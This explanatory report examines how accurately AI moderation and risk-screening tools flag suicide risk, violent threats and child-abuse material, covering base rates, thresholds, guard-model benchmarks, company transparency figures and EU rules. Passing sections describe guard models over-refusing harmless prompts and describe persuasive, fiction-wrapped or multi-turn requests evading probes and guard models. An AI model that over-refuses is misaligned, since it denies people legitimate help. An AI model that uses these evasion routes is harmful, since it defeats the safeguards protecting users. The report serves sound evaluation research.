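A reviewer can check right away whether a system correctly recognised danger in a conversation by reading it, but this takes judgement. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to distressed users for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, though they were assessing the replies and not the danger to the users. Reviewers can check a prediction only after time has passed, and by then the company's response may have changed what happened.

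Most people who express suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, with records of whether they had suicidal thoughts. Among people outside psychiatric care, about 0.3% of those who expressed such thoughts died by suicide over an average follow-up of nine years. The figure was 3.9% for current and former psychiatric patients who expressed them.

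Across all the studies, only 41% of the people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, so a person who expressed none could still be at risk. Stated plans were a stronger sign of risk than unspecified suicidal thoughts, but only four studies measured plans.

Software that recognised every expression of suicidal thought perfectly could therefore still be wrong more than 99% of the time when used to predict death. The individual studies differed widely, and people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a doctor, so the percentages may not apply to chats. A flag can be useful even when the percentage is low, because someone who says he wants to die is in distress and may need help whether or not he would have acted.

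### How well models predict suicide

Psychiatric researchers have tried for decades to predict suicide, mostly from health records and questionnaires. In a 1983 study by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny, 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives, and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017, *Pokorny's complaint*).

Computer models for predicting suicide still produce many false alarms. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models based on data from more than 14 million people. Most scored at least 0.80 on overall accuracy, which the reviewers considered good, but most had a precision of 1% or less for suicide deaths.

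Both results can be true because overall measures of performance often don't account for the base rate. One widely used measure is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person who later harmed themselves a higher score than one who didn't. This measure compares people in pairs, but a screening system has to pick out a few people from thousands.

The newer machine-learning models have much the same weakness. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the models caught 45% of suicides and wrongly flagged about 5% of other people. Precision was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment.

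Some of the individual studies reported much higher precision. One reason is that researchers often compare similar numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves, which makes self-harm look far more common than it is. Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by using base rates from the studies that followed whole groups.

They also calculated how a typical model would perform in other populations. A useful summary of a model is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, which came to between 6.5 and 9.9 in the pooled results. With a ratio of 10, precision would be:

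| Outcome and group | Share affected within a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The invented classifier in the worked example has a ratio of 900. A tool that recognises obvious content might reach that, but it would be far too optimistic for a tool meant to predict what people will do.

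Making a model stricter reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Predicting suicide attempts and suicide deaths following outpatient visits* reports that the 5% of visits to mental health specialists with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of later suicides, so the model missed slightly more than half. Even in this group, 0.26% of patients died by suicide within 90 days and 5.4% attempted it.

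Spittal and colleagues concluded that such models are too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues were more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025). Of the 167 models they found, they identified five that performed well on data from people outside the original study. But more than 90% of the models had never been tested this way, and all the studies that developed models had flaws likely to distort their results. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of their 53 studies as having a low risk of bias. The evidence is weak on both sides, but precision is low largely because the outcomes are rare, so better-run studies are unlikely to solve the problem.

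### Where to set the threshold

A company that screens for danger has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, set out a method for doctors that works for any decision of this kind. Let *p* be the probability that a case is real, *B* the benefit of acting on a real case, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when:

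*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Their example is surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. They assume that 95 of every 100 women with an undetected cancer would die or suffer severe harm, compared with 15 of every 100 whose cancer doctors detect, so *B* is 80. Needless surgery would seriously harm 5 in 100, so *C* is 5. The threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. At that threshold, the model they studied found 98% of cancers but also flagged 39% of women with benign tumours. At a threshold of 50%, it flagged 10% of women with benign tumours but found 76% of cancers.

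The same reasoning supports different thresholds for different responses to a chat. If a company thinks finding one real plan justifies 1,000 needless readings by staff, it should send a reviewer any chat with more than about a 0.1% chance of containing one. If it thinks finding one real plan justifies only four mistaken police visits, it should call the police only when the probability is above 20%. These values are invented, and people will disagree about them, since the user who gets the police visit isn't the person the warning protects.

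A classifier's score can't be used directly as *p*. The man's message scored 0.83 for "threat of violence". If the company had calibrated that score on examples of which half were threats, such a score would be about five times as common among threats as among other messages. When only 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a real threat, the chance that this one does would still be only about 1 in 20,000. Suicide researchers make a similar mistake. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found 41 models whose developers had adjusted for the rarity of self-harm or suicide, mostly by artificially raising its share in the training data. They found only one whose developers had then recalibrated it to the real rate.

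No threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed dangers, because dangerous and harmless people sometimes write the same thing. If a novelist and a killer both type that someone "won't see the new year", their messages get the same score, and any threshold flags both or neither. More context might distinguish them, as the thriller does in the hypothetical case.

In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI acknowledges that it may sometimes alert parents to possible self-harm when there is no real danger, and argues that alerting them is better than staying silent.

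### When a mostly wrong flag is still useful

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that whether a model's precision is too low depends on what happens to the people it flags. Many false positives may be acceptable if being flagged does no harm and the help that follows has other benefits.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, put numbers on this for the United States. They modelled two responses and counted a response as cost-effective if each additional year of healthy life cost no more than $150,000:

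| Response | Yearly cost per person | Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | Precision needed for attempts | Precision needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and follow-up | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

By this standard, regular contact is worth paying for even if only about 1 in 1,400 people flagged would otherwise have died by suicide. Ross and colleagues say several existing models already meet the requirements.

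Spittal and colleagues reply that when a model misses more than half of the people who will harm themselves, those people go without help. They say hospitals could instead offer effective care to every patient who comes in after self-harm. A chatbot can similarly show a crisis line to anyone who mentions suicide, without trying to predict who will attempt it.

The case for mild responses is also based on modelling. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. They also warn of "alarm fatigue", in which repeated false alarms lead staff to pay less attention. In the worked example, a reviewer would close an average of 111 harmless cases for every real one, and might well be reading less carefully when the real one arrived.

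The argument also doesn't apply to every response a chatbot company might choose. A user shown a helpline number they don't need loses a few seconds, but a mistaken alert to a parent can expose something a teenager was not ready to discuss, and a mistaken police visit can be dangerous. A full calculation for chatbots would also have to count users who stop confiding in the chatbot after a false alarm, including some who later need help.

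## Tests of screening tools on labelled examples

Working out how many of a tool's flags will be wrong requires knowing its recall and false-positive rate. Outside researchers estimate both with a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of examples that people have labelled as dangerous or harmless. They run the tool on every example and count how often its answers differ from the labels.

### How researchers build a benchmark

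Labelling takes judgement, especially when the question is how much danger a person is in. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Kim, a psychiatrist, defined four levels of severity and assigned each post to one:

| Level | What the post contains | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no sign that the writer is at risk, such as worry about a friend | 127 |
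| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | 54 |
| Behaviour | Thoughts about particular methods, access to means, or urgency | 123 |
| Attempt | A recent or imminent attempt, a goodbye, or an immediate plan | 212 |

Two other psychiatrists labelled 20 of the posts using the same written definitions. Any two of the three psychiatrists disagreed on only two or three posts, never by more than one level. That is close agreement, but both colleagues work in Kim's department, and Kim alone labelled the other 496 posts.

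Leaving out doubtful cases makes labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real screening, where a company can't discard messages that its own staff would find borderline. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing collections into one benchmark. In one of them, people had rated statements about social groups from 1 to 5 for toxicity. Hu treated statements rated 4 or 5 as content to flag and those rated 1 or 2 as content to leave alone, and discarded those rated 3.

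Hu checked the labels by having two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items. They scored 0.89 and 0.87 for agreement with the existing labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.92, which could mean they share some mistakes.

Benchmarks also contain a far higher share of dangerous messages than real traffic. About half of Hu's items are harmful, and 65% of the Reddit posts fall into the two most severe levels. By comparison, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. Hu balanced the items so that a tool couldn't score well by flagging everything. Krishnan and colleagues deliberately kept more posts from the levels that had too few, and warn readers not to use their sample to predict precision or the number of alerts in live use.

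Many papers report a single summary score called F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect tool has an F1 score of 1, or 100%. An F1 of 83% could mean that precision and recall are both 83%, or that recall is 95% and precision only about 74%. Outside researchers often can't explore this trade-off between precision and recall, because commercial products such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety give a decision without an explicit risk score, as *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes. Researchers can then test only the vendor's chosen threshold.

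### How much the tools differ

Hu gave the same 1,400 or so items to a range of language models and asked each whether to flag them. These are some of the results, averaged over the seven collections:

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 92.3% | 84.8% | 53.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 45.9% | 9.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 92.5% | 27.2% | 82.7% |
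| Qwen2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 91.3% | 18.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 75.1% | 5.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 80.6% | 9.7% | 85.6% |

Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini had nearly the same accuracy but made different kinds of errors. Gemma wrongly flagged almost five times as many harmless items as GPT-4.1 mini, while GPT-4.1 mini missed more than three times as many harmful ones. Llama's high recall means little because it flagged nearly everything.

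These models are small, and much stronger ones existed by late 2026, so the table is a poor guide to the best performance now possible. Some of the spread may also come from the threshold for flagging. Hu counted an item as flagged whenever the model scored "flag" higher than "do not flag", but a company could require a larger gap between the two.

Adjusting the threshold works best when a model's confidence is informative, but often it wasn't. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. On harmless items, Llama's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. For every model, sending the least confident decisions to people reduced the errors among the rest, though some models improved much more than others. Reviewers who see only these doubtful cases will miss any mistakes the model made confidently.

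Hu also tested four guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. They raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories their developers had documented. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found the opposite weakness in Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2, which blocked safe content much more often than they let unsafe content through.

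Results for guard models depend heavily on which harmless examples the researchers choose. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%). It also rejected 2.2% of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke needless refusals. Two other tools rejected just one and three of the 1,805 prompts, but the paper attributes this to more permissive detection rules and reports that Llama Guard was better at stopping attacks.

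Comparisons are fairer when researchers hold one kind of error constant. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports the share of harmful prompts a tool catches when it wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. The paper's own guard model, built for finance, health care and law, caught 86.2%. The model's developers also created the benchmark, and a tool is likely to do better on its developers' benchmark than elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives Safety Reasoner, the company's internal tool for applying written policies, an F1 of 82.8% on a public moderation benchmark from 2022 and 81.3% on another, ToxicChat. The two versions that OpenAI released for anyone to download both scored 82.9% on the 2022 benchmark and between 79% and 80% on ToxicChat. The smaller one did at least as well as the larger one on both, so a developer might save computing power without losing accuracy.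 The report's comparison gives only F1, so a developer couldn't tell from it whether to expect more false alarms or more misses.

### Tests on suicidal statements

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested three tools on 1,800 messages, about 131 of which concerned self-harm. One was a filter from Verily, a health technology company that also created the dataset. The others came from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

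| Tool | Self-harm messages missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 8 | 6 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 39 | 286 | 70.2% | 24.3% |
| NVIDIA's guard model | 21 | 793 | 84.0% | 12.2% |

(The paper appears to print the counts of misses and false alarms for OpenAI and NVIDIA in each other's columns. Only the order given here fits its figures for recall and precision.)

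Verily's filter did far better, but it was tested on Verily's own data. The other companies' false alarms may also be more reasonable than they look. About half of the 1,800 messages described some kind of mental health crisis, so some of the 286 messages that OpenAI's model wrongly flagged for self-harm may have described a different kind of crisis. Its 39 misses are harder to excuse, because the tool has categories specifically for self-harm and still missed nearly 3 in 10 self-harm messages.

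A company also needs to know how serious a case is. "I wish I wasn't here" and "I have the pills and picked a night" both express suicidal thoughts, but a psychiatrist would respond to them very differently. Krishnan and colleagues, who give these examples, found that OpenAI's moderation model separated the two higher levels of severity from the two lower ones with an F1 of 0.86. But calling every post high-risk would have scored 0.79, because so many of the posts were severe.

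When the researchers used the model's scores to sort posts into all four levels, its average F1 across the levels fell to 0.395, and it put too many posts in the most severe level. OpenAI didn't design the tool to grade clinical risk, but a company that used its scores to decide whom to alert would treat many unhappy people as emergencies.

Krishnan and colleagues improved language models' results by giving them a prompt in which Kim defined each level and explained what a clinician looks for, such as a plan or access to means. The average F1 rose 42%, to 0.562, without further training. Kim wrote both the prompt and the labels, so part of the gain may come from the models matching one psychiatrist's judgement. But he wrote the prompt before labelling any posts, so he could not have adjusted it to fit the labels.

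Asking the models to reason before answering made them worse on the long, untidy Reddit posts and better on a second set of short statements written by clinicians. A company that tests on short, clean statements could therefore choose a method that does badly on what distressed people actually write.

### Mistakes that keep recurring

The error researchers test for most directly is flagging **harmless messages that contain alarming words**. XSTest, a 2024 benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, contains safe prompts that look unsafe, including figures of speech and questions about violent historical events or fictional characters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to "kill" a computer process. That paper's guard model wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. Hu found that even the better-balanced general-purpose models,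 such as Gemma, raised more false alarms on XSTest than on a collection of ordinary chatbot queries.

Fiction and role-play can resemble a jailbreak, a prompt written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, because many jailbreaks wrap a dangerous request in a story. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested a probe on harmless prompts written in this style, after setting the probe's threshold using harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the chatbot itself refused only 4%. Setting the threshold this way had reduced false alarms on one kind of prompt but increased them on the other. A company that tunes its software after complaints from programmers could similarly increase false alarms for novelists without noticing, unless it tests both kinds of writing.

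**Dark humour** is hard to label correctly, because someone who posts a bleak joke may be coping, or may be asking for help in the only way that feels safe. *FigSIM* (2026), a study of memes about suicide, ran three moderation tools on images that expressed suicidal thoughts. The least sensitive tool flagged 39% as self-harm, and the most sensitive, Microsoft's, flagged 62%. The researchers hadn't labelled which memes were harmful, so the images a tool didn't flag aren't necessarily misses.

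Screening tools have trouble with quotation and concern for others because a worried friend uses some of the same words as the person at risk. A quarter of the posts in the Reddit benchmark (127) belong to the lowest level, where people share resources, comfort someone or describe another person's crisis. Software that reacts only to the subject would flag all of them.

**Dialect and reclaimed slurs** can mislead labellers as well as software. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers were less likely to call it offensive. Some of the software's bias therefore came from labellers who misjudged how the writers were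 using familiar words.

Developers have since tried to correct a related error, in which a classifier reacts to the name of a group. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, which describes a 2024 model, explains how the company generated pairs of training sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which is hateful when the subject is "Latino" but not when it is "black blanket". Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier version raised its score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. OpenAI says that this reduced the bias "to some degree". The training dealt with group names, not with the separate problem of recognising how members of a group speak.

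Accuracy in **other languages** is also hard to judge. OpenAI reports that the 2024 model was more accurate than its predecessor across 40 languages, but that doesn't show how far accuracy in any of them still lags behind accuracy in English. Krishnan and colleagues used only English posts.

**Indirect wording** causes screening tools to miss harmful messages. In Hu's benchmark, OLMo did not flag a statement that called for excluding a group of people but contained no slur. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* reports that chatbots refused 65% of harmful requests when people changed only the surface wording, but only 5% when the requests used persuasion. The best probe caught 26% of the persuasive requests. These were requests for harmful help, so the percentages don't apply directly to veiled threats like "won't see the new year".

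**Danger spread over a conversation** is even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues, cited in *HE-Guardrail*, found that even guard models that read a whole session are substantially vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, especially when the attacker adapts to the chatbot's replies. Most of the results above come from tests on single posts or prompts. Such tests would leave out the conversation from two weeks earlier that the reviewer in the hypothetical case relied on.

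### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

The most detailed public account of one deployed tool is the model card that OpenAI (2026) published on November 16, 2026, for its new classifier for child sexual abuse material. A model card describes how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it works. This classifier screens images, so the numbers in the card can't be applied to software that reads text.

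In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that companies used software to detect abuse images, grooming and self-harm without standard documentation of its errors. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers designed to detect abuse images that investigators hadn't already identified. Some vendors train their classifiers on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. The second method can miss an image if the child's face is hidden, but customers usually can't find out which method a vendor uses.

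OpenAI trained and tested its classifier on confirmed abuse material, using restricted data from past cases that it could access through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It reported the results by estimated age, race and sex. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlighted the largest gap they found, which was by race. The classifier caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

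The difference looks larger when counted in misses. Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 of those tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups, a difference of two and a half to four times. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories are a poor measure of what people look like, and that the gap matters in practice only if the test images resemble real ones. They credit OpenAI for publishing the figure and expect other companies' classifiers to have similar, undisclosed biases.

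The classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, added the classifier to its own product on launch day. François, its founding president, co-wrote both articles on model cards. The praise for OpenAI's openness therefore comes partly from a partner, though one that had been asking for such disclosure for months.

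The card separates tests on stored images from an evaluation in live use, and has a section on how to interpret precision in live use. ROOST reports that the card explains why precision measured on a test set can look very different on real traffic. The 48% drop in flags comes from an evaluation on images that users had uploaded. That evaluation compares the classifier with OpenAI's existing tool, so its results are relative. Precision roughly doubled, but that could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to nearly 80%. The two tools found about the same number of abusive images, but both may overlook the same kinds.

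Partners' results give some idea of performance elsewhere, but each measured something different, so another company couldn't use them to predict its own results. The 72% from fal was the precision of high-confidence flags, and SafetyKit's 90% was recall for drawings and animations only. A third partner, invideo AI, found that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, Newsroom America reports. This lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that its flags were less accurate than fal's, because a ban also depends on a company's rules and what else it knows about the user, and invideo AI may have included flags with lower scores.

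Independent researchers can't easily repeat these tests, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children could keep a secure test collection. Developers would submit their software and receive scores without handling the images. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent testing in its card, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate such tools are.

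### From a test score to live use

A good benchmark score is a reason to prefer one tool to another for the kind of content in that benchmark. It is a much weaker guide to how often the tool's flags will be right once a company starts using it.

Benchmarks contain a much larger share of dangerous messages than real conversations do, which makes precision look too high. GPT-5.4 mini's error rates imply a precision of 89% on Hu's balanced items, but only about 0.4% if 1 message in 2,000 were dangerous. Researchers also often choose harmless examples that are unusually easy to mistake for dangerous ones, which has the opposite effect. Most real messages are about recipes, homework or computer code, and a tool should make fewer mistakes on those. Precision at that rate would then be higher than 0.4%, but how much higher can't be calculated from the benchmark.

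Companies can get a better answer by testing on their own traffic. Precision is easier to measure than recall, since reviewers already read flagged conversations and can record how many were harmless. To measure recall, they must also read unflagged conversations to find dangerous ones that the software missed. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contained real planning of violence, reviewers would have to read about 10 million randomly chosen conversations to find 100 examples. Nearly all of those 10 million would be private conversations of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

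## What figures from running systems show

The figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their running systems mostly cover banned accounts, successful appeals, and reports to the authorities. These figures show how often the companies act but give only limited evidence of how often they are wrong. The closest thing to a checked error rate comes from software that monitors schoolchildren, because officials in one Kansas district judged whether its alerts were justified.

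### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its figures for each half-year. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
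| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans (Anthropic, 2026). The increase in bans alone can't explain the increase in reversals. The totals are consistent with Anthropic having banned a larger share of people by mistake, or with its staff having become more willing to reverse a ban.

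The 11% covers only the bans that people appealed, about 3.5% of the total, so it is not the share of all bans that were mistaken. If all the other bans were correct, about 42,000 were wrong, or 0.4% of the total. If the others were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true figure could lie outside that range because Anthropic decides the appeals itself, and it might reject a valid appeal or give a second chance to someone who did break the rules.

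People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of everyone Anthropic bans. A paying customer who has lost months of work has a strong reason to complain. A spammer with 500 accounts might abandon them all or write a script that appeals every ban. Someone who lost an account after writing about violent thoughts might not want a stranger to read the conversation again.

The bans also cover very different kinds of rule-breaking. Anthropic (2025) said its bans in late 2024 were for breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which concerns where people may use its products. The company used the same description in July 2026, so the broader wording doesn't explain that year's jump.

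Combining these cases in one figure can hide a high error rate for the dangerous ones. Suppose a company bans 900,000 accounts for being in the wrong country and gets 1% of them wrong. It also bans 100,000 for harmful content and gets 20% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is only 2.9%.

Appeals also don't capture every screening mistake. If the software wrongly flags a novelist's chat and a reviewer closes the case, an employee has read a private conversation, but there is no ban to appeal. Dangerous users whom the software never flagged don't appear in the figures either.

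### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Both companies also count their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. In early 2026 it made 15,079 reports. Part of the growth probably comes from searching more widely, since Anthropic (2025) mentioned only hash-matching in August 2025 and its later updates add classifiers.

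For early 2026 Anthropic also breaks the reports down by how it found the material:

| Source of the report | Reports | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-matching | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |

(The three rows add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than Anthropic's total.)

This breakdown is useful because the two methods make different mistakes. A hash match identifies an image that someone has already confirmed as abuse, whereas a classifier estimates what a new image shows. Anthropic doesn't give the share of either group that was wrong. The 193 reports in the last row include the kinds of abuse that consist largely of words, so the total is very weak evidence of how well software recognises danger in a conversation.

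OpenAI files far more reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the national centre's reporting channel, for the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. In its report for early 2025, OpenAI explains that it may file several reports about the same user or image and that the total includes supplemental reports, so the number of people involved could be much smaller.

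The centre reviews the reports and sends them to the police, but OpenAI's totals don't show how many the police judged to be criminal. A 69% increase could mean that more people uploaded abuse material, or that the software found more of it or made more mistakes.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI has published only one figure on threats of violence, more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. ChatGPT has over 900 million users, so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. In the worked example about rare dangers, reviewers had about 1,700 cases from 100 million conversations. OpenAI must be applying a much stricter standard than the reviewers in that example, or finding far fewer threats. The count doesn't show how many police visits were mistaken or how many real threats went unreported.

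Rijo notes that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or distinguish threats against particular people from broader plots. It also did not report how many users or conversations the cases came from, or their outcomes. OpenAI says that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and supports this with links to two news reports about individual cases. Those cases make up at most 1% of the referrals, and OpenAI chose them, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens after a referral.

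Without an earlier quarter for comparison, readers can't tell whether 200 is a lot for OpenAI. Even a clear increase might come from more violent users, from the firmer wording OpenAI published in April on notifying police, or from having more people to read flagged chats. Staffing could matter a great deal, because if reviewers have a backlog, the number of referrals depends partly on how fast they can work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

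OpenAI separately reports the requests for data that it receives from the police and other government agencies:

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Requests that led OpenAI to disclose data | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information other than content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it made more than 200 referrals of its own, while governments had sent it 28 emergency requests in the previous six months. OpenAI now seems to contact the police in urgent cases much more often than they contact it. This makes the company's own judgement more important, and outsiders have so far had almost no way to check it.

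The Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised for early 2027 could help. It will cover July to December 2026, and OpenAI plans to update it every six months. The company says it will include anonymised examples, policy changes, findings on how well the safeguards work, and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not listed the metrics it will publish. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of chats that end automatically, or error rates for the software that estimates users' ages.

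The referral count would be much easier to judge if readers also knew how many conversations the software flagged for violence, how many of these the reviewers read, how many they closed as harmless, and what the police found in the cases they received.

### What European law requires

The European Union asks companies for error rates under its Digital Services Act, which governs how online services deal with illegal content and enforce their own rules. Services must report on their moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms and search engines must do so twice, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. The reports now follow a common template. Kieran Maynard writes that its table on automated moderation covers accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language.

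OpenAI's 2024 report came before the template and gave no error rate. For 2025, the company published its data in the new format. The accompanying *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that human oversight and other safeguards are meant to limit "erroneous or disproportionate outcomes", but it doesn't say how common those outcomes are and refers readers to the spreadsheets for all figures.

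The letter contains some warnings for anyone who uses the spreadsheets. OpenAI records a warning to a user under the template's category for suspensions, so someone who only received a message may appear to have lost access. If the company removes content and also closes the account, it counts two actions. A median response time of "0 hours" means between one and 30 minutes. OpenAI also cautions that its data may not be comparable with other companies' or with its own from other years. The European Commission, however, says that the common format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, though that volume doesn't show which company makes better decisions.

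The overview in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise gives no error rate. The report covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. Anthropic says that the reporting template doesn't always suit a service like Claude. The overview does describe the classifiers, which are versions of Claude that the company has either instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once during a conversation, each to detect a different kind of harm.

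Even a published accuracy rate can be hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. If 99.2% is the share of removals that were correct, TikTok wrongly removed about 220,000 items. If it is the share of all content that the systems judged correctly, the proportion of mistaken removals could be far higher, as with the invented classifier for planned violence. Precision for each type of danger would be much more informative to a chatbot user than overall accuracy.

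On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that from January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates and submit to independent audits. Officially vetted researchers will be able to request data about those risks, which include harm to minors and to mental well-being, and about whether OpenAI's precautions are adequate.

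A vetted researcher might use that right to ask what share of self-harm flags reviewers close as harmless. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to answer, because it is designated as a search engine and people often use ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, the new duties might not cover the private conversations where most signs of violence or self-harm would appear.

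The stricter rules probably won't apply to Claude for now. Anthropic calculated that it averaged well below 45 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2025.

### Alerts from school monitoring software

Many American school districts pay companies to scan what pupils write and search for on school devices, which can include their questions to chatbots. Roughly 1,500 districts used software from one of these companies, Gaggle, to monitor about 6 million pupils, according to an Associated Press and Seattle Times investigation carried by Fortune (2025). These companies also keep their false-alarm rates private, so a district knows how often alerts are wrong only if it keeps its own records.

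Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to an August investigation by the Associated Press, also carried by Fortune (2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of these incidents to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. By their standard, precision was a little over one third.

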